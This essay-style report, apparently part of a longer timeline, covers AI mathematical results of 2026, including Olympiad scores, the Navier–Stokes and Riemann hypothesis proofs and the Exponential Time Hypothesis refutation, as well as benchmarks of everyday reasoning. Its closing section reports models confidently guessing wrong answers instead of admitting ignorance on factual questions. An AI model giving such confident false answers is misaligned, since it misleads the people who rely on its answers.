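Two months later, AI systems achieved their first perfect scores at an IMO. The Chinese companies Huawei and Xiaohongshu each announced 42 out of 42 at the July 2026 contest in Shanghai, according to an AFP story in The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper. Only seven of the 666 contestants had perfect scores. The companies received the problems after the students had finished, and they had a limited time to submit answers. Xiaohongshu said that the rules prohibited human help and that the organisers marked the solutions, which answers some of the objections raised in 2025.

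Deedy Das, an investor at Menlo Ventures, gave the same problems to models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Moonshot and the start-up Axiom Math, and reported 42 points for all four. His test was informal, but it suggests that perfect scores were no longer unusual for the best systems, so the contest could no longer rank them.

Mathematicians normally do well at the Olympiad many years before they publish in a top journal, but AI systems did these things in the opposite order. OpenAI's model had failed to solve the hardest Olympiad problem a year earlier, and its successor disproved the unit distance conjecture before any system had a perfect IMO score.

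### AI in ordinary mathematics

On 1 August, OpenAI announced ten more mathematical advances by an unreleased model named Astra, including solutions to three Erdős problems. *Measuring Progress in Reasoning Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (2026) cites two other announcements from that summer. Levent Alpöge presented a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a famous statement about polynomials, and Anthropic published a theorem about the zeros of the Riemann zeta function, the subject of the Riemann hypothesis.

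AI also became common in less prominent work. In April 2026, 4% of new mathematics preprints acknowledged the use of AI, according to Epoch AI's *AI in math*. By August, 25% did, and 6% credited AI with a substantial contribution to the research. Authors decide what to acknowledge, so part of the increase may reflect greater openness. Still, the 6% is evidence that AI was useful for more than searching the literature or correcting grammar.

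Some mathematicians changed their plans. Noga Alon of Princeton, who had solved a few dozen Erdős problems, told Quanta Magazine that he had stopped working on them because there was no point any more. On the day he received the Fields Medal, Tsimerman announced that he was leaving academia for OpenAI.

### Descent from the Olympiad models

Google's research system, Aletheia, is closely related to its Olympiad model. It runs on an advanced version of Gemini Deep Think and has separate parts that write, check and revise proofs, much like Huang and Yang's procedure. *Accelerating Scientific Research with Gemini* (2026) describes another research version of Deep Think as similar to the models used at the IMO, and explains its training in almost the same words Google used for the gold-level model.

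The connection is even closer for Harmonic, which used Aristotle for both the 2025 Olympiad problems and the Erdős problems a few months later.

OpenAI has disclosed less. It said that its First Proof work built on earlier results, including the gold-level model, and that the new model's training focused on keeping its reasoning rigorous over many hours. It described the model that solved the unit distance problem only as new and general-purpose. That model may build on the methods that Alexander Wei's team developed for proofs, but OpenAI has not published enough to confirm this.

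AlphaProof's specialised design turned out to be less important than it had seemed. *h1* (2026) reports that DeepSeek V4 Flash, a general language model, did better than AlphaProof on a set of research-level problems in Lean. The model needed only a large enough budget and a simple program that let it keep revising its proofs.

The 2025 Olympiad results were better evidence about research than the 2024 results, because Google and Harmonic applied much the same systems to the 2025 Olympiad and to research. This supports the argument from general methods but not the comparison with human medalists, which is unrelated to how these systems were built.

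### Failed attempts

Wood warned that the unit distance result doesn't reveal how often AI had claimed a proof and been wrong. Litt made a related point about how AI found its best results. A mathematician chooses a few questions and studies them deeply, while the companies ran their models through whole lists of problems and solved some of them. To judge such a success, one needs to know the length of the list. OpenAI's announcement doesn't give it. Only a few projects published their failures along with their successes:

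| Project | Problems tried | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind, January 2026 | 700 that Bloom listed as open | 4, plus 9 with existing solutions |
| Google DeepMind, May 2026 | 353 open Erdős problems with statements in Lean | 9 |
| First Proof, second batch | 10 that mathematicians had solved but not published | 7, by at least one of four systems |
| FrontierMath Erdős | 68 open Erdős problems, chosen for interest and difficulty | 2, by the best of five systems |

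The last row comes from *FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, who gave every system the same budget of $300 per problem. GPT-6 Astra solved two problems, for a score of 3%.

AI did far better on First Proof, whose problems already had proofs of at most eight pages, than on unsolved problems. But even a success rate of 2 or 3% produces a steady supply of theorems if a company can afford to try hundreds of problems. Google DeepMind's May run cost a few hundred dollars per problem. A person who solved nine open problems in a few months would seem brilliant, partly because a person couldn't attempt 353 in that time.

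### The one-year predictions

*Mathematics in the age of AI* (2026), an essay from August, shows that agreement with such predictions depends heavily on their wording. It conjectures that "some AI tools" will soon manage "some research-level mathematical tasks", at some expense and with some human supervision. Nearly everyone would accept a weak version of this, and the public debate is about which stronger versions are true.

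Sheryl Hsu predicted new theorems and contributions to research by 2026. The rapid progress behind her prediction continued, and the prediction came true with the unit distance proof. If "by 2026" meant before the year began, the evidence is much weaker, consisting mainly of Schmitt's problem and the easy version of Problem 124.

Reuters paraphrased Jung as predicting that mathematicians would crack unsolved frontier problems with AI in less than a year. In February 2026 this was still debatable, because the problems that his own team had solved were minor. The unit distance result settled it two months before the deadline, since many specialists had worked on that problem. Mathematicians only checked the AI's work on that result, but another result from May fits even a strict reading of the prediction, in which they must use the AI themselves. Barreto and Price, who had worked with language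 models, wrote a paper with Tao and other mathematicians that resolved Erdős Problem 1196, about sets of whole numbers in which none divides another. Jung had also been right to emphasise ordinary language, because OpenAI's model found its proof without Lean.

Eric Schmidt expected world-class AI mathematicians by June 2026. He was right, with about two weeks to spare, if a single paper worthy of the *Annals* is enough. But what people mean by the term is closer to a series of results that would make a person one of the leading mathematicians, and by then there was only one result of that standing. In the same weeks, four public systems together left three of First Proof's ten problems unsolved. A world-class mathematician also chooses good questions, which neither First Proof nor the Erdős problems tested. Even by this stricter standard, Schmidt missed by months at most, as OpenAI's ten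 results in August and the more famous proofs of that autumn showed.

Marcus and Davis had called Schmidt's forecast "pure fantasy". They were right that it would not come true in time, but it was less unrealistic than they claimed. Ten months after they wrote, AI disproved a conjecture that had stood since 1946.

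## September to December 2026: AI proofs of famous open problems

On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced that its AI agents had solved one of the Millennium Prize Problems, which Alexander Wei had called "still very far away" just over a year earlier. Ten weeks later, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, published a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he and Claude, Anthropic's AI model, had found.

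### The Navier–Stokes problem

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how a fluid's motion changes over time. One part lets a flow reinforce itself, so that a swirl can tighten and speed up. Another part, for viscosity, smooths the flow out. The prize problem asks whether viscosity always keeps a smooth three-dimensional flow smooth. If it doesn't, some smooth flows can develop a singularity, where the speed grows without limit in a finite time.

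A much simpler equation shows how that can happen. Suppose a quantity starts at 1 and grows at a rate equal to its own square. After t seconds it equals 1/(1 − t), so it reaches 10 after 0.9 seconds and 1,000 after 0.999 seconds, and at one second it has no value.

The proof in OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) shows that the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow can break down. It settles a version of the problem in which a smooth outside force acts on the fluid, which the official statement allows. Konstantin Kakaes wrote in Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) that, if the proof held up, it was by far the most important one an AI model had found.

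According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved Navier-Stokes problem*, OpenAI had started training a new model in late August. Days later, its researchers saw rumours online that a competitor had solved Millennium problems, so they set the model to work on all six that were still open. Navier–Stokes looked unexpectedly promising, and the company moved its computing power there. By the final stage, 10,000 agents (programs that work on their own) were tackling the problem at once, and they finished after about 88 hours. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Claims Solution To “Millennium Prize Math Problem” In Just 88 Hours* (2026) reports that the agents exchanged 2.7 million messages and produced about 130 billion tokens. Translating the proof into Lean and checking it took another 17 hours.

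Wei had estimated that a Millennium problem would take a person tens or hundreds of thousands of hours. Ten thousand agents working for all 88 hours would total 880,000 agent-hours. Agent-hours aren't equivalent to human hours, but the comparison shows how running agents in parallel let OpenAI get around a difficulty Noam Brown had raised in 2025, that nobody can quickly test a model that has to think for months. The run cost millions of dollars, about 1,000 times what OpenAI had spent on its earlier mathematical results.

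People chose the problem and carried ideas from one group of agents to another. OpenAI's Dan Roberts compared this to a bumblebee pollinating flowers. It is hard to say how much those ideas mattered.

A dispute over credit makes the human contribution even harder to judge. Hours before the announcement, Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University had posted their own AI-assisted work on three related equations. Buckmaster said that OpenAI took up the problem only after word of this research spread, then pursued the same unusual approach that the two had spent months developing. OpenAI admits that it concentrated on the problem because it had heard others were working on it, but denies having seen their work. The result is stronger evidence of AI's ability to do research if the agents found the approach unaided than if somebody pointed them towards it.

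On 20 November, Alpöge and Buckmaster announced a stronger solution than OpenAI's, as Understanding AI reported. Hardly anyone noticed, because Alpöge announced the Riemann proof the same day.

### Hundreds of results at once

On 6 October, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts of results from the same model, grouped into 372 families. A family may include a main result, its consequences and alternative proofs, so the number of manuscripts is not the number of solved problems. The next day the company withdrew three manuscripts because a sign error had invalidated an argument in one and the other two relied on it. That left 719, the total given in Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026). The company also revised 14 others. OpenAI says its own audit found the error, while Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026)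 credits outside experts.

One result is a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how hard it is for a computer to find even approximate solutions to certain problems. Another is a faster way to multiply matrices (square tables of numbers). For tables with n rows, the school method takes about n³ steps, and the best previous method took about n^2.37. The model's method takes about n^2.25, but it isn't practical yet.

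Humans contributed little in most cases. Staff posed about 4,000 problems, and nearly every paper came from a single prompt to a single agent. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* reports that each result took, on average, computation equivalent to roughly three hours of ChatGPT Pro's thinking. Mowshowitz (2026) reported in *New Math from OpenAI* that the prompt told the model to solve the problem even if it was "open". Barreto and Price had used a similar trick in the winter, making Erdős problems sound easier than they were.

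If each family answers one of the questions, the model solved about 9% of them. The true rate could be higher, since OpenAI published only what it considered significant. GPT-6 Astra, an earlier OpenAI model, had solved 3% of the problems in *FrontierMath Erdős*. But the two lists differ, and OpenAI has not said which problems its model failed to solve. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), wanted OpenAI to publish those failures. He also said, in Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, that people should treat the claim about single prompts as unverified until they can use the model themselves.

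Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026) reported that 127 of the solved problems came with Lean code at release. That is about a third of the 372, and OpenAI later raised the share of formalised main results to about 42%. For the rest, readers have to rely on proofs written in prose. Sutherland expected most of the results to be right or repairable, but some to contain serious errors. Kevin Buzzard looked at 30 manuscripts connected with his field. Only seven seemed relevant to him and only one had a Lean proof, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026).

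### The quasi-Riemann hypothesis

The most surprising result in the October release concerned the Riemann zeta function. For numbers s greater than 1, this function is the sum 1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + 1/4^s + .... Mathematicians extend it to complex numbers, which have a real and an imaginary part. The function is zero at infinitely many complex numbers whose real part lies between 0 and 1. The Riemann hypothesis, from 1859, is that all of them have real part 1/2.

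These zeros control how irregularly the prime numbers are distributed. A smooth formula estimates how many primes lie below a number x. If no zero has a real part above some value θ, the estimate is off by at most roughly x^θ. For example, there are about 5 × 10^77 primes below 10^80, and under the Riemann hypothesis the estimate is off by at most roughly 10^40.

OpenAI's model proved that no zero has a real part above 7/8, a weaker statement known as the quasi-Riemann hypothesis. In the example, this limits the error to roughly 10^70. That is much worse than 10^40, but mathematicians had never proved the bound for any θ below 1. They could exclude zeros only from a region next to the line with real part 1, and that region narrows as the imaginary part grows. The number theorist Alex Kontorovich wrote that a person who proved this would get an instant Fields Medal.

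This result was one of the exceptions to OpenAI's fixed procedure. A person also edited the write-up to make it readable, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*.

### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

Later that month, AI overturned the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a basic assumption of theoretical computer science. The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some choice of values for n yes-or-no variables satisfies every condition in a list, where each condition involves three of the variables. Trying all the choices takes 2^n attempts. Cleverer methods were known, but each additional variable still multiplied their work by a fixed factor. The hypothesis was that no method could avoid this kind of growth.

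On 26 October, OpenAI released its AI's refutation of the exponential time hypothesis, a method for solving 3-SAT whose running time grows more slowly than any exponential. It came with a Lean proof, and other researchers posted simpler proofs within days, as the computer scientist Lance Fortnow (2026) reported in *The Exponential Time Refutation*. Anthropic also published a refutation, *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026). An internal Claude model had found its core on 16 October with no human input. The new method is still far too slow to settle whether P equals NP, the most famous question in computer science.

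Luck with a single system is unlikely to explain why two companies' models refuted the same hypothesis in one month. With the simpler proofs, specialists could soon follow the idea, which they could not do with the next result.

### The Riemann hypothesis

On Friday 20 November, Alpöge posted a four-page note and a Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis. The proof has about 17 million lines in 175,187 files. A person reading one line a second for eight hours a day would need more than a year and a half to read it.

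Even after Lean accepts a proof, the theorem at the top of the file might not correctly state the Riemann hypothesis, the proof might rest on an extra assumption, or Lean itself might have a bug. The Lean and Mathlib communities dealt with all three possibilities within a day.

The formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis was the easiest part, because it already existed before there was a proof to check. Loeffler and Stoll (2025) describe adding it to Mathlib in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*. Alpöge's theorem matches Mathlib's definition exactly, according to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026). Sutherland's log of the checks shows that the five main theorems use only Lean's three standard axioms.

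To guard against bugs, people ran the proof through several independent checkers, some written in other programming languages. Two of these, con-leche and con-ron, have formal proofs that they cannot accept an incorrect proof. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) quotes the communities' joint statement of 21 November: "We have full confidence that Alpöge's proof of the Riemann Hypothesis is correct". Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, repeated the checks and found no errors.

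The proof also covers the generalised hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions, relatives of the zeta function that describe, for example, how many primes end in 3 or in 7. It doesn't cover every wider family of functions that mathematicians expect to follow the same pattern.

The Clay Mathematics Institute still listed the problem as unsolved on 22 November. Its rules require publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians, so the listing is not evidence against the proof.

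### What Alpöge did and what Claude did

Alpöge chose the approach, which descends from a 1969 argument by Sergei Stepanov. Stepanov proved a similar hypothesis in a simpler setting, where the question becomes how many solutions certain equations can have. He constructed a polynomial that is zero many times over at every solution. A polynomial of degree 1,000 has at most 1,000 zeros, counting repeats, so if it is zero ten times over at each solution, there can be at most 100 solutions.

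To show that a zero repeats, you differentiate the polynomial and check that the result is zero at the same place. This step doesn't carry over to prime numbers, because nobody knows how to differentiate a whole number. Alpöge had noticed that two quite different ideas worked together in a simplified version of the problem, and he guided Claude towards the corresponding situation in the real one. There, a chain of "theta lifts" could replace the repeated zeros. A theta lift turns one highly symmetric function into another, and each lift in the chain fills part of the role of a repeat.

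Claude worked out how long the chain had to be. To study the primes up to X, it proposed √X lifts, or a thousand lifts for the primes up to a million. In a note that Mowshowitz quotes at length, Alpöge describes this as one of tens of such moments and writes that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line".

IBTimes UK's *What Is the Riemann Hypothesis?* (2026) reports that Alpöge acknowledged a limited mastery of some of the mathematics the proof used by then, particularly higher-rank automorphic forms. In a footnote he warned that his account of Claude's parts came from a machine-written summary and "might make zero sense". Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* mentions that he referred doubters to the Lean code.

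Alpöge's account of the collaboration is the only one, and he works for Anthropic, so he might be giving Claude too much credit. His admission that he can't explain his own proof is some evidence against this, since a mathematician has little to gain from admitting it.

Alpöge's contribution was probably essential in 2026. Anthropic had asked Claude for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that summer and got a smaller new result about the zeta function instead. OpenAI's agents had tried it in September along with the other open Millennium problems but solved only Navier–Stokes. Alpöge's timeline starts with a step that OpenAI announced on 6 October and ends on 16 November, so he and Claude also built on work by a rival company's AI.

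### What mathematicians still lack

Above all, they lack an explanation that people can follow. Clubic's *Claude aide un chercheur à proposer une preuve de l’hypothèse de Riemann* reported that, just after the announcement, several specialists had run the proof but none had understood it. A written version existed, but it was a machine-generated draft of more than 250,000 pages, which Alpöge considered unreadable. He said he felt guilty about publishing without an explanation and promised to write one. Rubinstein has since released a draft exposition, and other researchers are trying to extract shorter arguments from the code.

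This matters because mathematicians wanted more than confirmation that the hypothesis is true. Most already believed it, and many had proved theorems that assumed it. Those theorems now hold without the assumption. But Terence Tao had said in March that people prize such problems partly because a solution should require a new kind of mathematics or a new connection between fields. The new mathematics may well be somewhere in the 17 million lines. In IBTimes Australia's *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis*, Hector Pasten of the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile said that a proof people understood would complete a partial dictionary between branches of mathematics, "something like a Rosetta Stone".

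Tao had made a related complaint about the Navier–Stokes result. He compared solving problems to lifting weights in a gym, where the benefit comes from the effort, and AI to a machine that lifts the weights for you. In an open letter after that result, 28 Fields medalists warned that companies which use open problems to test their models may close off lines of inquiry without producing new techniques or understanding. More than 8,000 colleagues signed the letter.

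The October manuscripts had the same problem on a smaller scale. Melissa Lee of Monash University wrote that a colleague couldn't understand the paper about one of his favourite problems. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the texts AI slop, though Pasten thought the ones he had looked at cited other people's work better than before.

A second proof may be easier to read. Hours after Alpöge's announcement, Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted a manuscript of more than 900 pages by Alessandro Maria Masullo, a postdoctoral researcher who had worked on the generalised hypothesis for twelve years without AI. Masullo says the manuscript is far from finished and has many problems.

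### Forecasts just before the proof

| Who | When | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Matt Schwartz | December 2024 | Bet $200 on a proof of the Riemann hypothesis by the end of 2026 |
| Metaculus | July 2026 | A proof in the 2040s |
| Superforecasters | 2026 | A 10% chance that another Millennium problem would fall by the end of the year |
| Tao | 35 days before the proof | Needs "something beyond current AI", "maybe 2050" |
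| Metaculus | About a week before the proof | A proof around 2035 |

The superforecasters' figure comes from the Forecasting Research Institute, as reported by Understanding AI, and the others come from Mowshowitz. Daniel Litt lost an even-odds bet, apparently the one with Schwartz, that there would be no proof by 2026. The terms favoured Litt, because most people thought a proof very unlikely when he made the bet. Mowshowitz thought the bet should have been very easy to hedge, since a small bet on a proof at the long odds available elsewhere would have covered the loss.

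Measured in bits, as in Christiano's bet, the superforecasters did 2.3 bits worse than someone who said 50%. Claude would have done far worse. When asked for the chance of a proof within 40 days, it answered 0.05% and called anything above 0.5% "badly miscalibrated". The Metaculus date probably makes Metaculus users look slower to change their minds than they were, since many of them rarely update their entries.

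Tao's remark is the most informative of these. He made it in mid-October, so he already knew about the gold-level and perfect Olympiad scores, the unit distance proof, Navier–Stokes and the quasi-Riemann hypothesis. Even with this evidence, one of the best mathematicians alive expected to wait decades for something that took five weeks. Experts seem to be poor judges of which problems are hard for a machine, even in their own subject.

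At least one writer named the right date, in a fictional timeline from July 2026 that had the hypothesis resolved on 21 November. This was presumably luck, since the same timeline had AI overturn Gödel's theorems the following February.

Opinion reversed after the proof. Within about a week, the probability on prediction markets that somebody would settle P versus NP before 2028 rose from 5% to more than 50%. Mowshowitz, who is not an AI sceptic, thought this was an overreaction.

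### Scoring the open-ended predictions of 2025

| Who | View in summer 2025 | What happened by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Buzzard | It was an open question whether machines would get from contest techniques to modern research | They did, including on problems where experts had found the known techniques too weak |
| Litt | A Riemann proof was not clearly on the horizon | It came 16 months later, but hardly anyone saw it coming even then |
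| Riehl | AI arguments were subtly wrong at the cutting edge, and she wanted proofs that software can check | Unchecked proofs still contained errors, but the most famous results came in Lean |
| Brown | AI was close to contributing substantially to scientific discovery | True in mathematics |
| Wei | The Millennium problems were still very far away | Wrong, since one fell about a year later |
| Asher | AI might go far beyond the best mathematicians by July 2027 | Not due yet |

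Buzzard asked a question, so he can't be wrong in the way Wei was. But he had also seen no evidence of machines making progress where every known technique is too weak, and the unit distance result did not resolve that doubt. The Unique Games Conjecture is a better test, because specialists had worked on it for decades. One of them was Dana Moshkovitz, whose husband, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, wrote that she had worked towards a proof for as long as he had known her. The Riemann hypothesis is the extreme case. In 2024, Buzzard said everyone knew it was ridiculous to test a machine by asking it to prove the hypothesis. A machine proved it 28 months later, with a mathematician's help.

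Alpöge's proof is what Emily Riehl had asked for, a proof that nobody has to take on trust or study before believing. But mathematicians also want to learn from a proof, and for now hardly anyone can learn from this one.

Brown's forecast came true in mathematics, but these results can't show whether it also holds for laboratory science. He had argued that AI matters much more once it is slightly better than the best people. Mediafax's *OpenAI publică soluții complete sau parțiale pentru 372 de probleme matematice* reports that Timothy Gowers thought AI had gone from the level of a mediocre doctoral student to a top researcher's during 2026. If Gowers is right, AI had only just reached the point Brown described. Asher's forecast would require it to go well past that point by next summer.

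Wei's forecast was too late, although his own trend in task length implied that AI could solve such problems by autumn 2028. He thought that date was too optimistic, but OpenAI solved Navier–Stokes two years before it.

### Whether the medal was good evidence

The optimists of 2025 were closer to the truth about research mathematics than the doubters, but that doesn't mean the Olympiad scores were a good reason for optimism.

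The case that they were rests on similar methods. The Decoder's *OpenAI’s math gold hints that AI may soon tackle even longer* describes the gold-level model of July 2025 as a general reasoning model that relied on reinforcement learning and a lot of test-time compute, perhaps with several agents. The Navier–Stokes run largely fits this description, except that it used 10,000 agents. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI called that result the culmination of an "arc" over the past twelve months. Jerry Tworek said in 2025 that the gold-level model's training system had also helped produce a model that came second in a long programming contest, so the system was not limited to Olympiad problems.

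The reliability that Greg Burnham noticed in the five gold-level proofs also seems to have lasted. More than half of the main results in OpenAI's October release came without a Lean proof, yet the company had to withdraw or revise only 17 of the 722 manuscripts in the first days. Nobody had had time to read most of them, so the real number of errors must be higher. But many mathematicians would have been delighted to find a bad manuscript, and a model that could only guess, like those that Petrov and colleagues tested in March 2025, would have failed much more obviously.

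However, the systems that produced the famous proofs were not the ones that reached gold level. They came 14 to 16 months later, and OpenAI didn't start training its Navier–Stokes model until more than a year after the contest. OpenAI has not published enough about its Olympiad and Navier–Stokes models to show how much they have in common. The amount of computation had also grown. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which solved five Olympiad problems under Huang and Yang's procedure, could use 32,768 tokens per request, while the Navier–Stokes agents used about four million times as many in total. Because the later proofs took new models and far more computation, the Olympiad results were of little use for predicting when they would come.

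The most famous results also came in a form that software can check. In July 2025, people were excited by the claim that models had learned to do work that software can't mark. OpenAI and Google reached their gold-level scores without Lean, but nobody would have believed a 17-million-line proof without it. In this respect AlphaProof, with its silver-level score and long case analysis, looks more like a forerunner of the Riemann proof than the gold-level models do.

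To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that in early 2025 a language model had a 90% chance of reaching gold level that July if AI was going to prove famous theorems by the end of 2026, and a 45% chance if it wasn't. A gold would then double the odds of famous theorems, so someone who had started at 5% should have moved to about 10%. A failure would have been more informative, because it would have cut the odds to less than a fifth of what they were. Proving Olympiad problems reliably is close to a precondition for proving harder ones reliably, so failing to reach gold would have been a bad sign, but reaching it left most of the question open.

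The real numbers are unknown, but the medal roughly fit this pattern. It was fair evidence that language models had overcome one obstacle, their inability to write a sound proof, but poor evidence about the remaining obstacles. Later tests on real research problems soon made it redundant. By the summer of 2026, a forecaster who knew about the unit distance proof could learn almost nothing more from a perfect score in Shanghai.

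Gold-level scores in 2025 were also a poor guide to which AI systems would solve famous open problems. Google and Harmonic both reached gold level that year, but none of the famous proofs of autumn 2026 came from them. Anthropic did not announce a gold-level score in 2025, and in March of that year its Claude 3.7 had averaged 1.5 points out of 42 on the USA Mathematical Olympiad. Twenty months later, one of Claude 3.7's successors supplied the steps that Alpöge could not.

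## Everyday reasoning in the same years: tests and correlations across tasks

The optimists of 2025 expected the new training methods to improve reasoning in general, not only in mathematics. One way to check is to test AI systems on everyday reasoning, meaning tasks that most adults manage without training, such as reading a clock, spotting a trick question or filling in a form on a website. An employer would assume that an IMO medalist could do these things.

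AI systems that reached gold level at the Olympiad could still fail at simpler tasks. The Hans India's *Google DeepMind CEO* reports that Demis Hassabis described AI as having "jagged intelligence" on a Google podcast. Gemini with Deep Think had reached gold level but could fail at simple games. Firstpost's *‘Jagged intelligence’* (2025) quotes him as saying that it "still makes simple mistakes in high school maths". NDTV's *AI Can Win Math Gold But Miss Easy Sums* reports that he drew the same contrast at a summit in New Delhi in February 2026 and said that AI with human-like general intelligence had not yet arrived.

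Medalists make careless mistakes too, so the remark means little without a measure of how often the models fail. TinyFish (2026), drawing on Stanford University's AI Index, reports that Deep Think read analog clocks correctly 50.1% of the time on a test called ClockBench, compared with about 90% for people. But reading a clock takes vision as well as reasoning, and Olympiad problems are text, so a fairer comparison would also use text.

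### Trick questions

SimpleBench is a test of this kind. Its questions are about space, time and social situations, and many contain a trick. According to Epoch AI's *SimpleBench*, the test has 213 questions with six possible answers each, and every model answers the full set five times.

Random guessing would score about 17%. On the late 2025 leaderboard published by SimpleBench, the small OpenAI model GPT-4o-mini has only 10.7%. A model can do worse than chance only if something draws it towards wrong answers, which is presumably the purpose of a trick question. The better models developed as follows:

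| Model | Leaderboard | Score |
|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | Late 2025 | 41.7% |
| GPT-5 | Late 2025 | 56.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, June 2025 version | Late 2025 | 62.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Late 2025 | 76.4% |
| Claude Fable | 2026 | 81.9% |
| GPT-6 Astra Pro | September 2026 | 86.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | September 2026 | 86.6% |
| Average of nine people | | 83.7% |

The Claude Fable score comes from a later version of the SimpleBench page, and the scores for the last two models come from a summary by Tabbit.

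Gemini 2.5 Pro could solve five Olympiad problems with Huang and Yang's procedure, but it scored 21 points below ordinary people on these questions. A human medalist would have been able to answer such questions years before winning a medal. Models caught up with people about 14 months after the gold-level scores, around the time of the Navier–Stokes proof.

The models have probably not overtaken people by much, if at all. Tabbit reports that its nine participants answered 25 questions each. With only 225 answers, chance alone could move the human average by about five points in either direction. The participants were also native English speakers with at least high-school mathematics, so they don't represent adults in general.

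### Humanity's First Exam

*Humanity’s First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) is a newer test of whether models get easy questions right every time. It tried 18 models on 544 questions that most people can answer without special knowledge. One question is how many coffee mugs in the foreground of a photograph have no steam rising from them. Another is the colour of the third letter of each word on a neon sign.

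The questions come in groups of four close variants. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try and could solve every group given several tries. When Kelly and colleagues required a model to be right consistently, across repeated tries and all variants in a group, the average for these five fell to 86%. The weakest of the 18 models lost 80 percentage points in the same comparison.

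The drop to 86% is roughly what independent mistakes would produce. If a model answers each question correctly 97% of the time and its mistakes are independent, it has an 89% chance of getting four in a row right and a 61% chance of getting sixteen in a row right. These lower figures matter to someone who relies on a model for a routine job, because a single wrong answer may spoil the job.

But we can't use the exam to estimate how often models fail at easy questions in general, because its developers selected for failures. They tried each original question four times on each of five models from the first half of 2026, and kept it only if at least one of the 20 answers was wrong. A question that all five models fail 1% of the time would have an 18% chance of meeting this condition, and one they fail 20% of the time would have a 99% chance. The developers also required that a failure look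 absurd for such a capable model.

The exam therefore consists mostly of the easy questions that are hardest for models. On ordinary easy questions, the best models presumably score higher than 96% to 98%. People would also look careless on a test built from questions that one of five people had got wrong. Comparing the exam with Olympiad problems is also unfair, because a jury chose those problems without regard to what models could do.

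The selection can also make improvement look larger than it is. A question included because one model happened to get it wrong once will look easier the next time, even if no model has improved. Google's *We’re launching Humanity’s First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* reports significant progress on the exam over six months. Some of this must be real, since the five best models now miss so few questions. Google is also inviting the public to submit everyday questions that models still get wrong, so any additions will again be questions chosen because models fail them.

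### Looking at pictures

Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers in Humanity's First Exam. Letting the models reason for longer helped much less with pictures than with text, whereas more test-time compute had helped a great deal at the Olympiad. A model can find a gap in a proof by thinking longer, but that doesn't help with a picture if it miscounted the mugs to begin with.

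*HumanSightBench* (2026) avoided selecting questions for model failures. It argues that a test of human-level perception must establish what people can do independently of how models perform. Its 2,876 short questions, written on that basis, range from reading text in images to tracking objects. Models still showed consistent weaknesses, so the visual errors in Google's exam aren't merely a product of how that exam's questions were selected.

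*An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) contains 17 kinds of task that require looking back and forth across an image, such as counting tangled loops or the separate regions of a drawing. Three people averaged 96.1%. The best of six leading models, GPT-5.5, solved 9 of the 85 problems, and none in 11 of the 17 kinds. Claude Fable 5, which ranked near the top in reasoning and programming at the time, solved three problems. The six models solved largely different problems, so one model's success on a problem was a poor guide to whether another would solve it.

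In other visual tasks, models are ahead. *FlowBench* (2026) includes questions in which one must imagine a scene after something in it has moved:

| | People | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing objects, such as which is closer | 87.2% | 94.2% | 89.5% |
| Judging distances against a given limit | 71.3% | 85.6% | 80.6% |

The people and the models answered different subsets of the questions, so the comparison is approximate. People were right on 84% of the questions where the movement didn't change the answer, but on only 68.5% of those where it did. They tended to answer as if nothing had moved. So a test of seemingly ordinary spatial questions can still favour machines, and "everyday reasoning" is not a single ability at which people are always better.

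*MaRiO* (2026) compared people with Gemini 2.5 Pro on 81 questions that require combining what several observers see from different positions. Of the 60 questions that every person answered correctly, the model failed 19 (32%). Of the 21 that at least one person got wrong, it failed 10 (48%).

*MaRiO* concludes that human and model errors fall on largely different questions. Its data support this only in part, since the model failed more often on questions that people found hard. With only 81 questions, that difference in failure rates could be due to chance. But the model also failed questions that everybody got right, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that a system that solves Olympiad problems can be trusted with easy ones.

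### Guessing when a model does not know

A sensible adult who is asked for an unfamiliar fact will usually admit not knowing it. Artificial Analysis, an independent firm that tests AI models, measures this with a set of factual questions called AA-Omniscience. It takes the questions that a model fails to answer correctly and counts how often the model gave a wrong answer instead of declining. The firm calls this the "hallucination rate". Its figures from October and November 2026 vary widely:

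| Model | How often it guessed |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra, maximum effort | 59% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, maximum effort | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, high effort | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 4% |

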